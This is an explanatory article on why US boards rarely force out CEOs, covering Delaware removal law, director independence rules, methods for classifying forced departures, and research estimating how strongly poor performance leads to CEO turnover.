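# CEO bargaining power over boards and the rarity of forced CEO turnover

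## Boards, chief executives and the power to dismiss

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company for them. The board appoints a chief executive officer (CEO) to run the business day to day, sets the CEO's pay, judges the CEO's work and can dismiss the CEO. Boards of listed American companies seldom dismiss their CEOs; researchers classify only about 2 to 3 percent of CEOs a year as forced out. Economists and lawyers who study corporate governance, meaning who controls companies and how, have long disagreed about why the figure is so low and whether it should be higher.

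The CEO usually sits on the board too, so "the board" here generally means the other directors. The executive-search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) surveys the boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, every year. In its 2025 survey, the average board had 10.7 members, 9.2 of whom counted as independent of the company, and met 7.1 times in the year. On 65 percent of boards, the CEO was the only non-independent director.

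### Why shareholders need a board

Economists describe the relation between owners and managers as a principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act for them, but the agent has their own interests, and the principal cannot fully observe the agent's actions or ability. In a large company the shareholders are the principals, and there are too many of them to supervise the CEO directly. A shareholder who investigated the CEO would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every other shareholder, so most do not investigate. The usual remedy is a board, but its directors are also agents. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, trace the concern about directors to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that directors, as managers of "other people's money", would not watch over it as owners would.

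Hermalin and Weisbach sketch one possible reason to have a group of overseers instead of a single one. Suppose that N directors could together steal S dollars, that each would suffer a penalty worth p for doing so, and that any one of them could stop the theft at no cost. Each director's share is S/N, so the theft pays only if S/N is greater than p. With $10 million to steal and a penalty worth $1 million, a board of five would gain from stealing but a board of eleven would not. They do not offer this as a complete theory of boards, and it fits theft much better than dismissal. One honest director can block the theft in the example, but removing a chief executive normally takes a majority vote, so a single alert director can achieve little without allies.

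### Who can legally remove a chief executive

Most public American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. The statute gives shareholders no matching power to remove officers, including the CEO.

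A stockholder with a majority of the votes may still be unable to dismiss the CEO directly. John Gorman could vote a majority of both classes of stock in Westech Capital, a financial company in Austin, Texas. In July 2014 he used those votes to amend the bylaws, the company's internal rules, so that stockholders could remove officers directly. He then removed the CEO, Gary Salamone, and elected himself to replace him. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2015) held that the new bylaw was invalid and the removal had no effect. Noble reasoned that bylaws may set the procedure by which a board makes decisions, but may not take away its power to make substantive business decisions, including who runs the company. He doubted that a board without that power could set a long-term strategy.

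The same court reached a similar result in January 2018, when the founder of TradingScreen, a venture-backed company, tried to oust its CEO by the written consent of holders of a majority of the common stock. The court ruled that only the board could hire and fire officers, according to the lawyers Stark and Giovannelli (2018), in *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?*. Stark and Giovannelli note that the judge, unlike Noble, suggested that a bylaw limiting the board's power over officers might be valid, so the boundary is not completely settled. They advise investors who want a say over the CEO's job to write it into the charter.

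Without such a clause, shareholders who want to remove a chief executive must work through the directors. They can try to persuade the existing directors, vote them out when their terms end, or remove them early and elect people who will act, though some companies have legal defenses that slow this down. Elections have become somewhat more demanding for directors. Spencer Stuart found that 88 percent of S&P 500 boards used majority voting in 2025, up from 56 percent in 2008. Under that rule, a director needs a majority of the votes cast. Under the older plurality rule, an unopposed candidate could win with a single vote. Board membership still changes slowly. In its July 2026 update, Spencer Stuart (2026) counted 364 new independent directors across the index, the fewest in a decade.

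A board has no effective power to dismiss a chief executive who holds more than half of the votes, because the directors keep their seats only as long as the chief executive wishes.

### Inside, outside and independent directors

An inside director is an employee of the company, typically a senior executive who reports to the CEO and would be voting on whether to dismiss their own boss. Any other director is an outside director. An independent director is an outside director who also has no listed financial or family tie to the company or its chief executive.

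The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most companies with shares listed there to have a majority of independent directors. A director is not independent if, within the past three years, they worked for the company or a close relative was one of its executive officers. Directors are also disqualified if they received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, apart from directors' fees and pensions. The same applies if they currently work for a firm whose yearly business with the company exceeded $1 million or 2 percent of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years. An outside director may therefore not count as independent, as with a consultant whose employer depends on the company's fees. Companies in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes need not have a majority of independent directors.

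Two committees that matter to the CEO must consist entirely of independent directors. The nominating committee proposes candidates for the board. The compensation committee sets the CEO's goals, evaluates the CEO against them, and decides the CEO's pay, sometimes together with the other independent directors.

The specific tests for director independence cover ties that someone can document. A director can pass them despite being friends with the CEO or feeling grateful for the board seat. The full board must also decide that each independent director has no "material relationship" with the company, which leaves much to colleagues' judgment.

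Independence is supposed to improve monitoring, the effort a board makes to learn how good its chief executive is. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, distinguish watching what managers do from judging their ability. They doubt that boards can detect misconduct directly, since directors depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press to uncover it. Most of the theory therefore concerns how boards judge a CEO's ability and how they act on that judgment.

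The opposing concern is entrenchment, in which protection from dismissal lets a chief executive stay when shareholders would gain from a replacement. Long tenure does not prove entrenchment, since a CEO who stays for fifteen years because nobody better is available is not entrenched. But a CEO who survives two bad years because directors are loyal may be.

### What a board needs besides the right

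Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School, who began studying boards systematically in 1987, argued in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms* (Lorsch 2013) that the legal power to dismiss the CEO had given directors little everyday influence. To use it as leverage, they would have had to threaten the CEO's job or pay at every disagreement, which he considered impractical. Directors also need more than the legal right to dismiss a CEO. They need to know enough to judge the CEO, enough of them have to be willing to act, they need an acceptable replacement, and the cost of the change has to be bearable.

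Lorsch argues that directors are especially short of information. The typical board of the late 1980s met six times a year for about a day each time, and the median S&P 500 board in Spencer Stuart's 2025 survey also met six times. Experienced directors said that they had needed a year or more to understand the company's business, and they learned about it mostly from the CEO and the CEO's subordinates. Under Delaware law, directors have little incentive to look further, because they are protected when they rely in good faith on what the company's officers report. Lorsch also notes that boards made up of people with no ties to the company tend to have little experience of its industry. He doubts that such directors can be truly independent, because they have to rely on management to understand what they are overseeing.

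A board's willingness to dismiss a CEO depends partly on coordination among directors. Lorsch thought that a board's most practical source of power was its solidarity, because even a stubborn CEO would not hold out for long against a united group. A CEO may be able to hold out against a divided board. According to Gorman's complaint, one director moved to remove Salamone as CEO at a Westech board meeting in February 2015 and another seconded the motion, but Salamone and two allies voted to adjourn before anyone could vote on it. Gorman disputed whether Salamone and one of those allies were still directors. Directors also have conflicting personal incentives. Hermalin and Weisbach observe that a director can build a career on a reputation as an expert monitor, but that a reputation for not making trouble for CEOs is potentially valuable too.

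A board that dismisses its CEO also needs a successor. In a 2025 survey of nominating committee chairs, Spencer Stuart found that 84 percent of their boards had a formal emergency plan or had chosen an interim successor, but 69 percent of the chairs reported spending ten hours or less a year on succession. An interim successor is enough if the CEO falls ill. To fire a CEO who is merely disappointing, directors need a candidate they expect to do better, and ten hours a year is little time to find one.

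Dismissing a chief executive affects shareholders and directors differently. Shareholders pay for severance, the search and the disruption. TradingScreen's bylaws, for example, let the board remove an officer at any time but left the officer's contract rights intact, so a dismissal under a rule like that may still require a large payment. Directors face other burdens that shareholders do not, such as the unpleasantness of turning on a colleague. Directors may serve shareholders well by holding back because of severance and disruption, but holding back to spare themselves is a failure of oversight. An outsider would find it hard to tell which reason the directors had.

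### From passive boards to more active ones

Early field studies found that directors had the right to dismiss the CEO but little other power. In a 1971 study, Myles Mace concluded that directors gave advice, provided some discipline, and stepped in during a crisis if the company needed a new CEO. According to Adams and colleagues' summary, the discipline came largely from the CEO knowing that he would periodically have to appear before a group made up mostly of his peers.

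Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver were more pessimistic in *Pawns or Potentates* (1989), which drew on questionnaires and interviews with a large sample of directors. They wrote that directors were legally supposed to be potentates but in practice were more like pawns of the CEO. Two unwritten rules were much of the reason. Directors thought it improper to criticize the CEO in a board meeting, and also improper to talk among themselves when the CEO was absent, so those with doubts had almost no setting in which to discover that they agreed. In almost all companies the CEO also chaired the board and so controlled its agenda, and the CEO often had the most influence over who filled empty seats.

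In a survey by Demb and Neubauer (1992) that asked directors to describe their job, 75 percent mentioned setting strategy and overall direction, 45 percent mentioned overseeing top management, and only 26 percent mentioned succession or the hiring and firing of executives. Only about 4 percent of the directors sampled were American, so the survey is weak evidence about US boards.

By the end of the 1990s some observers thought this picture was out of date. MacAvoy and Millstein (1999) argued that boards had turned from rubber stamps into active monitors. They showed statistically that companies whose board procedures earned better grades from CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, also had better accounting results. That is only a correlation, and well-run companies may simply adopt good procedures. Adams and colleagues point to a more direct sign, a rise in the probability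 of dismissal since the 1970s.

The formal changes are easier to document. During the 1990s many boards began meeting without the CEO and putting independent directors in charge of choosing new members. After the accounting scandals at Enron, Tyco and WorldCom in the early 2000s, the stock exchanges required most of these practices. In 2004, 73 percent of S&P 500 chief executives also chaired their boards; by 2025 the share was 39 percent, according to Spencer Stuart. Lorsch considers it indisputable that boards governed better in 2012 than in 1987, although he relies partly on directors' reports about themselves. His account of Enron and Tyco also illustrates the limits of formal structure. Both boards had independent majorities and the standard committees, but after reading hundreds of pages of exhibits and testimony as a potential expert witness in lawsuits over the two companies, Lorsch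 concluded that the directors were in thrall to their CEOs.

### Four explanations for a low dismissal rate

A dismissal rate of 2 or 3 percent a year could mean that boards hire well, so few chief executives deserve to go. Boards may instead be slow to recognize a poor CEO, because results are noisy and poor performance can look like bad luck for years. Or replacing a CEO may cost so much that keeping a mediocre one is the right choice for shareholders. The least flattering explanation is that CEOs capture their boards. Hermalin and Weisbach write that a CEO has an incentive to "capture" the board to keep the job, and in their model a CEO gains the leverage to weaken the board by performing exceptionally well.

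Good hiring, slow learning about the CEO, costly replacement and captured boards can all make dismissal rare in the same company, and the dismissal rate alone cannot show how much each contributes. Evidence that a board looks weak does not settle the question either, because Adams and colleagues warn that a poor arrangement may still be the best solution available to a company with a hard problem.

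## How departures are classified and how many are forced

The figure of 2 to 3 percent a year is an estimate, because companies seldom announce that they have fired a chief executive. Researchers infer dismissals from press reports, the CEO's age and how the company handled the exit, and even careful researchers can classify the same departure differently.

### Why companies rarely say that they fired someone

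US securities rules do not generally require a listed company to say why its CEO left. The company must report the departure and its date to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. If the CEO also quits the board over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the dispute. According to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) by exechange, a research firm that tracks CEO exits at the 3,000 largest listed US companies, 30.8 percent of departure announcements between 2017 and 2025 gave no reason.

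Both the company and the CEO can gain from keeping the reason for a departure vague. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) notes that companies often call a forced exit voluntary so that the CEO can keep retirement and severance benefits. A firing might also void the clause that stops the CEO from joining a competitor. A CEO with a large shareholding or long tenure may be powerful enough to negotiate a dignified exit. Boards rarely dismiss a CEO "for cause", meaning for fraud or another breach defined in the contract, because the standard is hard to meet and the CEO may sue.

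Starbucks announced in a press release on August 13, 2024 that its CEO, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down" with immediate effect after 17 months. The release did not mention a termination, but in a regulatory filing the next day, the company described the departure as a termination without cause and said it was unrelated to any disagreement.

### Parrino's rule

Many studies sort departures with some version of a rule that the finance professor Robert Parrino published in 1997. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, applied it in these steps:

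1. If the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company fired the CEO or forced the CEO out, or that the CEO left over policy differences, the departure counts as forced at any age.
2. Without such a report, the departure of a CEO aged 60 or over counts as voluntary.
3. The departure of a CEO under 60 counts provisionally as forced, unless the newspaper gave death, poor health or another job as the reason. An early retirement escapes the label only if the company announced it at least six months ahead.
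4. The researchers then search the wider business press for each provisional case. They change the label to voluntary if the CEO took a comparable job elsewhere, or left for personal or business reasons unrelated to the company.

In a hypothetical case, the CEO of a struggling retailer retires at 58 with two months' notice, and the *Journal* reports the retirement without mentioning any pressure. The first two steps do not apply. Because the notice was shorter than six months, the departure is provisionally classified as forced. A press search finds no new job or private reason for leaving, so the classification remains. Had the CEO been 61, the departure would have counted as voluntary, even if the board had acted the same way. Seven months' notice at age 58 would also have made it voluntary, so a board can keep a dismissal from being counted as forced by giving at least six months' notice.

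The age cutoff matters because most CEOs leave near retirement age. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino classified 16 percent of 1,344 successions at large US companies between 1971 and 1994 as forced. The median departing CEO was 63, so for at least half of the departures only an explicit press report could have produced the forced label. The rule can also label a voluntary departure as forced, for example when a 55-year-old leaves abruptly for a private reason that the press never learns. Missed dismissals are probably more common, because many CEOs are past 60 when they leave and companies have many reasons to be discreet. The rule also does not consider company performance, so it cannot measure performance-induced turnover, meaning departures that would not have happened if performance had been good.

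### Reading the cases one by one

Gentry and colleagues did not use an age cutoff. Their coders, mostly supervised students, read press coverage and company filings on 4,141 CEO departures between 2000 and 2018 at companies that were or had been in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. They assigned each departure to one of eight categories: death, illness, dismissal for job performance, dismissal for personal conduct, retirement, a new opportunity, "other" (such as interim CEOs and mergers) and missing information. They presumed a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence that it was not.

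Excluding the "other" and missing cases, 1,023 of 3,450 departures, or 29.7 percent, were dismissals. Of these, 870 were for job performance and 153 for personal conduct. An independent coder reclassified 200 of the cases, and the results matched 87 percent of the time.

Gentry and colleagues also obtained the data behind three published studies. For 10 to 25 percent of the departures, the datasets disagreed about whether the CEO had been dismissed. Mechanical rules caused some of the disagreement. Donald Peterson left Avaya, a telecommunications company, at 57 as its profits fell sharply, but he stayed on as chairman for about two months. Some researchers treat a continuing board seat as a sign that nobody forced the CEO out, and one dataset classified Peterson's exit as voluntary. Another classified the exit of Ray Irani, the 75-year-old CEO of Occidental Petroleum, as voluntary, although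 he gave up the job after large institutional investors had demanded change. A few disagreements came from plain mistakes. One dataset listed Julian Day of Sears as fired, although the company was doing well and he stayed on its board for another 17 months.

Even close reading reveals only what became public. Board minutes might reveal more, but outsiders seldom see them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the CEO only 3.3 percent of the time, though in 63 percent of meetings they at least once asked for further information, took an initiative or failed to vote with the CEO. Eleven partly state-owned companies are weak evidence about American boards. But if open disagreement is this rare elsewhere, a board could lose confidence in a CEO and arrange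 an exit without recording a vote to dismiss.

### Dismissals as a share of departures and of all CEOs

Some writers report the share of departures that were forced, and others the share of all CEOs forced out in a year. Lyman's *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* covers listed North American companies from 1994 to 2019, a total of 42,513 company-years (a company-year is one company observed for one year). There were 5,005 departures, so about 11.8 percent of CEOs left in an average year. Under Parrino's method, 1,260 of those departures were forced, which is 25.2 percent of departures but only 3.0 percent of CEOs a year. The risk of being forced out peaked at roughly 4 percent a year early in a CEO's tenure and then generally declined.

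In a 2010 study of large US companies from 1970 to 2006, the economist Lucian Taylor found a lower rate of forced turnover, about 2 percent a year. Dismissals were less common in the earlier decades of that period, which may explain part of the gap.

Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, studied the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by sales. They defined internal turnover as any change of CEO, including retirements, at a company that stayed listed. It averaged 11.8 percent a year, and they estimated that 15 to 25 percent of it was forced, which implies a dismissal rate of 1.8 to 3.0 percent a year.

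| Source | Companies and period | Forced share of departures | CEOs forced out per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor | Large US, 1970–2006 | – | about 2% |
| Huson, Malatesta and Parrino | Large US, 1971–1994 | 16% | – |
| Kaplan and Minton | Fortune 500, 1992–2005 | 15–25% | 1.8–3.0% (implied) |
| Lyman | Listed North American, 1994–2019 | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500, 2000–2018 | 29.7% | about 3.6% (implied) |

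The last figure is 1,023 dismissals divided by 1,500 companies over 19 years. It is probably somewhat too high, because the dataset also follows some companies after they drop out of the index.

Classification errors could change these rates a good deal without making dismissal common. If one in ten of the 3,745 departures that Lyman counts as voluntary was a hidden dismissal, the annual dismissal rate would rise from 3.0 to 3.8 percent. If one in four was, it would rise to 5.2 percent. Even if boards had forced out every CEO who left, the rate would be at most 11.8 percent.

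### The trend since the 1970s

*Internal Monitoring Mechanisms and CEO Turnover* (Huson, Parrino and Starks, 2001) found that forced departures and the hiring of outsiders both became more common between 1971 and 1994. Boards' formal structure changed substantially over that period, but the relation between poor performance and dismissal did not change significantly.

Kaplan and Minton cite earlier studies of large companies that found annual CEO turnover, excluding takeovers, of 10.2 percent in the 1970s, 10.0 percent in the 1980s and 11.3 percent in the 1990s. In their own data, internal turnover rose from 10.3 percent in 1992–1997 to 12.8 percent in 1998–2005. Adding CEOs who lost their posts through mergers, bankruptcies and delistings brings the later figure to 16.5 percent. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* summarizes their 2012 update, which has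 data to 2007, as one in six Fortune 500 CEOs losing the job each year. That figure includes ordinary retirements and takeovers, so it is not a dismissal rate.

Forced departures also grew as a share of all CEO departures worldwide. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton surveyed the world's 2,500 largest listed companies and found that one in eight departing CEOs was forced out in 1995 and nearly one in three in 2006 (Amble, 2007, *Boards flex their muscles as CEO turnover stays high*). There were 357 departures in 2006, so between 4 and 5 percent of all the CEOs in the survey were forced out that year.

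The exechange series suggests a further rise in the United States, with forced exits making up 18.7 percent of departures in 2017, 41.6 percent in 2024 and 39.8 percent in 2025. The number of forced exits rose from 48 in 2017 to a record 134 in 2024, or from about 1.6 to 4.5 percent of the 3,000 companies. But 2017 was an unusually quiet year, and the share was already 36.8 percent in 2018. The exechange definition is also looser than Parrino's. It scores each departure on nine warning signs, including short notice, short tenure, a weak share price and an unclear reason, and counts a score of 8 or more as forced. Because a falling share price raises the score, these data are poorly suited to testing whether bad performance leads to dismissal.

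### The counts for 2025 and 2026

In *CEOs of Major Companies Are Being Replaced at a Record Pace* (February 2026), Small reported that companies replaced nearly one in nine CEOs in 2025, the highest rate since the financial crisis. Small credited the executive-search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, but the article's figure of 168 new CEOs matches the count in a rival firm's report, Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). That count covers the S&P 1500, so the rate was 11.2 percent, or about one in nine, as Small reported. The 2025 count was the highest since 2010, up from 157 in 2024.

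The 168 changes include all CEO departures, and Spencer Stuart does not say how many were forced. The departing CEOs were 61.8 years old on average, so many of the exits were probably retirements, although 37 percent had served five years or less. The 11.2 percent turnover rate is slightly below the average in Lyman's data for 1994 to 2019. It is a record partly because turnover was low in the years just before it.

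Most other counts for 2025 also show high turnover among large listed companies. The Conference Board, a business research group, reports accelerating turnover at large companies in *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). In a related release, *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies*, the group attributes part of the increase to delayed retirements and orderly handovers. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* gives 234 departures across major stock indices worldwide, 16 percent more than in 2024, although departures in the S&P 500 rose only from 58 to 59. A broader US count, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 CEO Turnover Report*, shows exits falling 9 percent to 2,032, even as exits from public companies set a record.

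Turnover then fell to 101 departures worldwide in the first half of 2026, from 118 a year earlier, according to O'Kelley and Combe in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, which continues the Russell Reynolds series. This was the lowest first-half total in the series' nine years. S&P 500 departures fell from 36 to 30. O'Kelley and Combe suggest that rising stock markets may have reduced the pressure for change. Forced exits for misconduct have increased, according to Ewen (2026) in *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*, but exechange linked only 44 of 2,705 departures over nine years to alleged misconduct.

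### Departures after activist campaigns

Activist investors buy a stake in a company and press for changes, sometimes including a new CEO. In a count by the bank Barclays, cited by Russell Reynolds Associates, 24 CEOs resigned in 2023 within a year of an activist campaign. The number rose to 27 in 2024 and a record 32 in 2025.

Some of the 32 CEOs would have left anyway, and activists tend to choose companies whose boards already have reasons to be unhappy, so the count does not show how many departures activists caused. Campaign numbers from Russell Reynolds Associates imply about 250 campaigns worldwide in 2025, 141 of them in the United States. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* puts ordinary turnover worldwide at 11 percent a year. At that rate, roughly 28 CEOs would have left within a year of a campaign even if activists had no influence. If the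 Barclays count covers only American companies, the expected number is about 16, and the record of 32 looks much more like an effect of activism.

The Conference Board has a narrower and more informative count, which includes only campaigns that explicitly sought to remove the CEO. ESG Dive reported that activists launched 127 of these between 2018 and 2025, and that about 38 percent, or roughly 48, led to a change of leadership. The number of campaigns rose from five in 2018 to 39 in the first ten months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, activists shifted their focus to mergers and acquisitions, and only 3 percent of campaigns worldwide demanded a change of management, according to Barclays figures that O'Kelley and Combe cite.

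## How strongly poor performance leads to departure

A low dismissal rate would be less worrying if the few dismissals happened mostly at companies that were doing badly. Economists check this by estimating turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of departure rises as company performance falls. If neither boards nor CEOs considered performance when deciding on a departure, the sensitivity would be zero.

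### The older estimates

Early studies compared how often CEOs were forced out at the best- and worst-performing companies. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, review seven such studies from 1985 to 2001 and report that the yearly chance of forced turnover was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher in the worst-performing tenth of companies than in the best-performing tenth.

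Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a CEO's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. Owning shares provided a large incentive compared with pay and dismissal, although most CEOs owned only a tiny fraction of their company. They concluded that the threat of dismissal did little to motivate CEOs. In a companion article, *CEO Incentives* (1990), they recommended strengthening that threat, and according to a note in a later version of the abstract, this has largely happened.

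Other researchers attributed the small difference to entrenchment and weak governance. But the estimates depend on which departures are classified as forced. If boards disguise many dismissals, and do so mostly at struggling companies, the older studies would have understated both the number of dismissals and their sensitivity to performance.

### Estimating departures without labelling them

Jenter and Lewellen do not try to decide which departures were forced. They estimate performance-induced turnover instead, whether the board or the CEO made the decision. They treat total turnover as the result of two independent processes, one that poor performance drives and another that has nothing to do with performance:

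total = other + induced − (other × induced)

The last term prevents double counting. A 65-year-old CEO may have planned to retire in the same year that the board would have fired him, but he can leave only once. Rearranging gives the performance-induced rate:

induced = (total − other) / (1 − other)

Suppose that 20 percent of CEOs at poorly performing companies leave each year and that 8 percent would have left regardless of performance. The performance-induced rate is then (0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 13 percent. Of 100 CEOs, 8 leave for unrelated reasons, and 12 of the other 92 leave because of poor performance. Poor performance would also have removed about one of the 8 who were leaving anyway.

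Researchers can observe total turnover, but they have to estimate the "other" rate, which does not depend on performance. Jenter and Lewellen estimate it in two ways. The simpler method takes the turnover rate in the best-performing tenth of companies as the "other" rate and attributes any turnover above it to worse performance. The second method estimates performance-induced and "other" turnover together. It lets performance-induced turnover fall smoothly toward zero as performance improves, which allows for some of these departures even at very successful companies.

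They applied both methods to 2,727 departures in 23,399 CEO-years at S&P 1500 companies between 1993 and 2011. They measured performance by share returns relative to the company's industry over about three years, scaled by the shares' volatility, and controlled for age, tenure and company size. The table compares their results with forced turnover under Parrino's rule. The forced figures come from a slightly smaller sample that ends in 2010.

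| Measure | Worst performers, per year | Best performers, per year | Average, per year | Share of departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced (Parrino's rule) | 7.3% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 24% |
| Performance-induced, simpler method | 12.2% | 0% (assumed) | 4.4% | 38% |
| Performance-induced, two processes | 13.3% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 55% |

"Worst" and "best" mean the bottom and top tenths of companies for the simpler method, and the 5th and 95th percentiles in the other rows.

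The extra departures come from exits that Parrino's rule counts as voluntary. The rate of these exits was 13.7 percent a year among the bottom 5 percent of performers and 6.8 percent among the top 5 percent, so they are related to performance. Total turnover among CEOs aged 60 or over also rises substantially when performance is poor, although Parrino's rule classifies almost none of their departures as forced.

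### Who decided that the CEO should leave?

A performance-induced departure need not be a dismissal, since a CEO may tire of a failing company and retire early without pressure from the board. Jenter and Lewellen argue that the distinction hardly matters for the company, because its future performance depends on whether a bad match ends, not on who ends it. The distinction matters more for judging the board, since a passive board could benefit from CEOs who give up on their own.

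In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, a 2015 draft of a paper published in 2018, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues tracked CEOs after they left. Only 5.5 percent of departing CEOs under 60 became one of the top four executives at another company in the sample within four years. The rate was no higher for CEOs whom the press had not described as forced out (5.3 percent) than for those it had (6.9 percent). Those who found such jobs typically moved to positions with about three-quarters of the expected pay. At S&P 1500 companies, the annual rate of departures with severance or similar payments was 4.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for departures that the press openly described as forced.

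In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Luck and CEO Turnover* (2015), Fee and colleagues went further and argued that researchers should treat the "vast majority" of CEO departures as involuntary. Their evidence does not quite support this. They had excluded CEOs who moved straight to an executive job elsewhere, which removes many of the people most likely to have left by choice. Some of the others may have been rich enough not to want another job. Their turnover rates are also consistent with many ordinary exits. About 16.3 percent of CEOs left each year in the worst-performing fifth of companies and 8.5 percent in the best-performing fifth, with an average of 11.2 percent. Under Jenter and Lewellen's simpler method, those figures imply that only about a quarter of departures were performance-induced. That is far from a vast majority, although the estimate is probably too low because it uses a single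 year of returns and treats every exit in the top fifth as unrelated to performance.

The severance payments and poor job prospects make it likely that boards pushed out many CEOs whose exits looked voluntary, but this evidence does not establish how many.

### Are exits at top performers unrelated to performance?

The simpler method depends on the assumption that no CEO in the top tenth leaves because of performance. The assumption has some support, because turnover nearly stops falling as performance approaches the top. Estimated total turnover drops by 3.3 percentage points between the worst tenth of companies and the next-worst, but by only 0.6 points between the second-best tenth and the best.

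The assumption could fail in two ways. Some CEOs in the top tenth might have stayed if performance had been even better, or another company might hire a successful CEO away. Either would inflate the "other" rate and make the performance-induced rate too low. In the example above, if 2 of the 8 percentage points of "other" turnover came from successful CEOs taking better jobs, the correct "other" rate at a struggling company would be 6 percent and the performance-induced rate would be 15 percent instead of 13. Jenter and Lewellen think poaching has little effect, because companies rarely hire another company's sitting CEO.

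Boards could look more active than they are if success persuades CEOs to postpone retirement. A 64-year-old at a thriving company might stay for two more years, while a similar CEO at an average company retires on schedule. The method would count the retirement at the average company as performance-induced, even if the board was happy with the CEO. This fits the definition, but it is not evidence of discipline. Postponed retirement probably does not explain most of the result, because under the simpler method about four-fifths of performance-induced departures occur in the worse-performing half of companies, and nearly half occur in the bottom fifth.

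Measuring performance by share prices creates two further difficulties. First, the measure includes the year of the departure, so a price fall that followed a sudden exit could look like its cause. But returns in each of the two previous years also predict departure, so this cannot be the main explanation for the link. Second, if investors expect the board to replace a poor CEO with a better one, the price may recover before the CEO leaves. This hides some of the poor performance and makes the estimates too low.

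The estimate that poor performance causes 38 percent of CEO departures looks cautious. The share that boards forced is less certain and could be lower.

### Long-serving chief executives

In an older study of a broad set of US companies, *CEO tenure and the performance-turnover relation*, Dikolli, Mayew and Nanda (2014) found that CEOs become less likely to be dismissed for poor performance the longer they serve. They noted that this could be because performance gradually reveals which CEOs are good, so those who survive deserve to stay, or because long tenure is a sign of weak governance.

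Jenter and Lewellen found the same decline in forced turnover, which fell by nearly four-fifths, from 4.6 percent a year in the second year of tenure to 3.3 percent in years 7 and 8 and 1.0 percent from year 17 onward. Performance-induced turnover fell by only about a quarter over the same periods, from 7.0 percent to 6.2 percent and then 5.3 percent.

They attribute much of the gap to the age cutoff in Parrino's rule. Someone who becomes CEO at 52 reaches the cutoff after eight years, so the measured rate of forced turnover would fall with tenure even if boards treated every CEO the same way.

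Founders show a similar pattern. Under Parrino's rule, their forced turnover rate is lower than that of other CEOs (2.5 against 3.1 percent a year), which could suggest entrenchment, but their estimated performance-induced turnover is slightly higher (7.9 against 6.9 percent). The latter difference is not statistically significant. In a summary of their paper, Jenter and Lewellen conclude that entrenchment is limited, because boards are willing to replace even founders and long-serving CEOs who underperform.

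That conclusion is a little too strong, because performance-induced turnover includes CEOs who chose to leave. A 67-year-old founder with a fortune may retire after two bad years even though no director would have dared to ask for a resignation. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that long-serving CEOs usually stay on regardless of performance, but weaker reason to think that their boards could remove them against their will. Jenter and Lewellen acknowledge that their results do not rule out growing entrenchment, and argue only that other forces seem to outweigh it.

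Some evidence also suggests that performance matters less later in a CEO's tenure. Coates and Kraakman, in *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies*, found that turnover depended significantly on performance during a CEO's first four years. Tenure patterns also differed between CEOs with large and small personal shareholdings. In Jenter and Lewellen's larger sample, the sensitivity of turnover to performance hardly declined for roughly the first ten years. It may have weakened after year 11, but those estimates are imprecise.

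### How far back boards look

Many models of CEO turnover assume that a CEO has a fixed level of ability, which the board gradually learns from company performance. Under that assumption, a result from eight years ago is as informative as last year's, so boards should weigh all past years equally. If performance equals ability plus random noise, and the board's initial estimate of ability is zero, its best estimate after t years is the sum of the yearly results divided by t + c, where c is larger if the board was more certain about the CEO at the start. With c equal to 2, each result has a weight of one-quarter after two years, but only one-tenth after eight. One more bad year should therefore lower the board's estimate less as the CEO's tenure grows.

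Jenter and Lewellen tested and rejected both predictions. They estimated how strongly each past year's performance affects the chance of a performance-induced departure. The coefficient was −0.21 for performance one year before the departure year, −0.13 for two years before, and −0.06 for three years before. When they added a fourth year, its coefficient was −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forced turnover followed a similar pattern, although the fourth year still had a small effect. The most recent years mattered most even for CEOs who had been in the job for seven or eight years.

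Boards therefore act as if ability changes. "Ability" here includes how well the CEO suits the company, which can change when a new competitor appears or the CEO gets tired. If ability drifts, the board should give older results less weight, because the CEO and the company have since changed, and the more ability drifts, the less weight they should get. If a year's change adds as much uncertainty as the board already had, the previous year's result should get half the weight of the latest one. Continual change also keeps the board from ever becoming confident about the CEO's ability, which would explain why a bad year still puts a CEO's job at risk after a decade.

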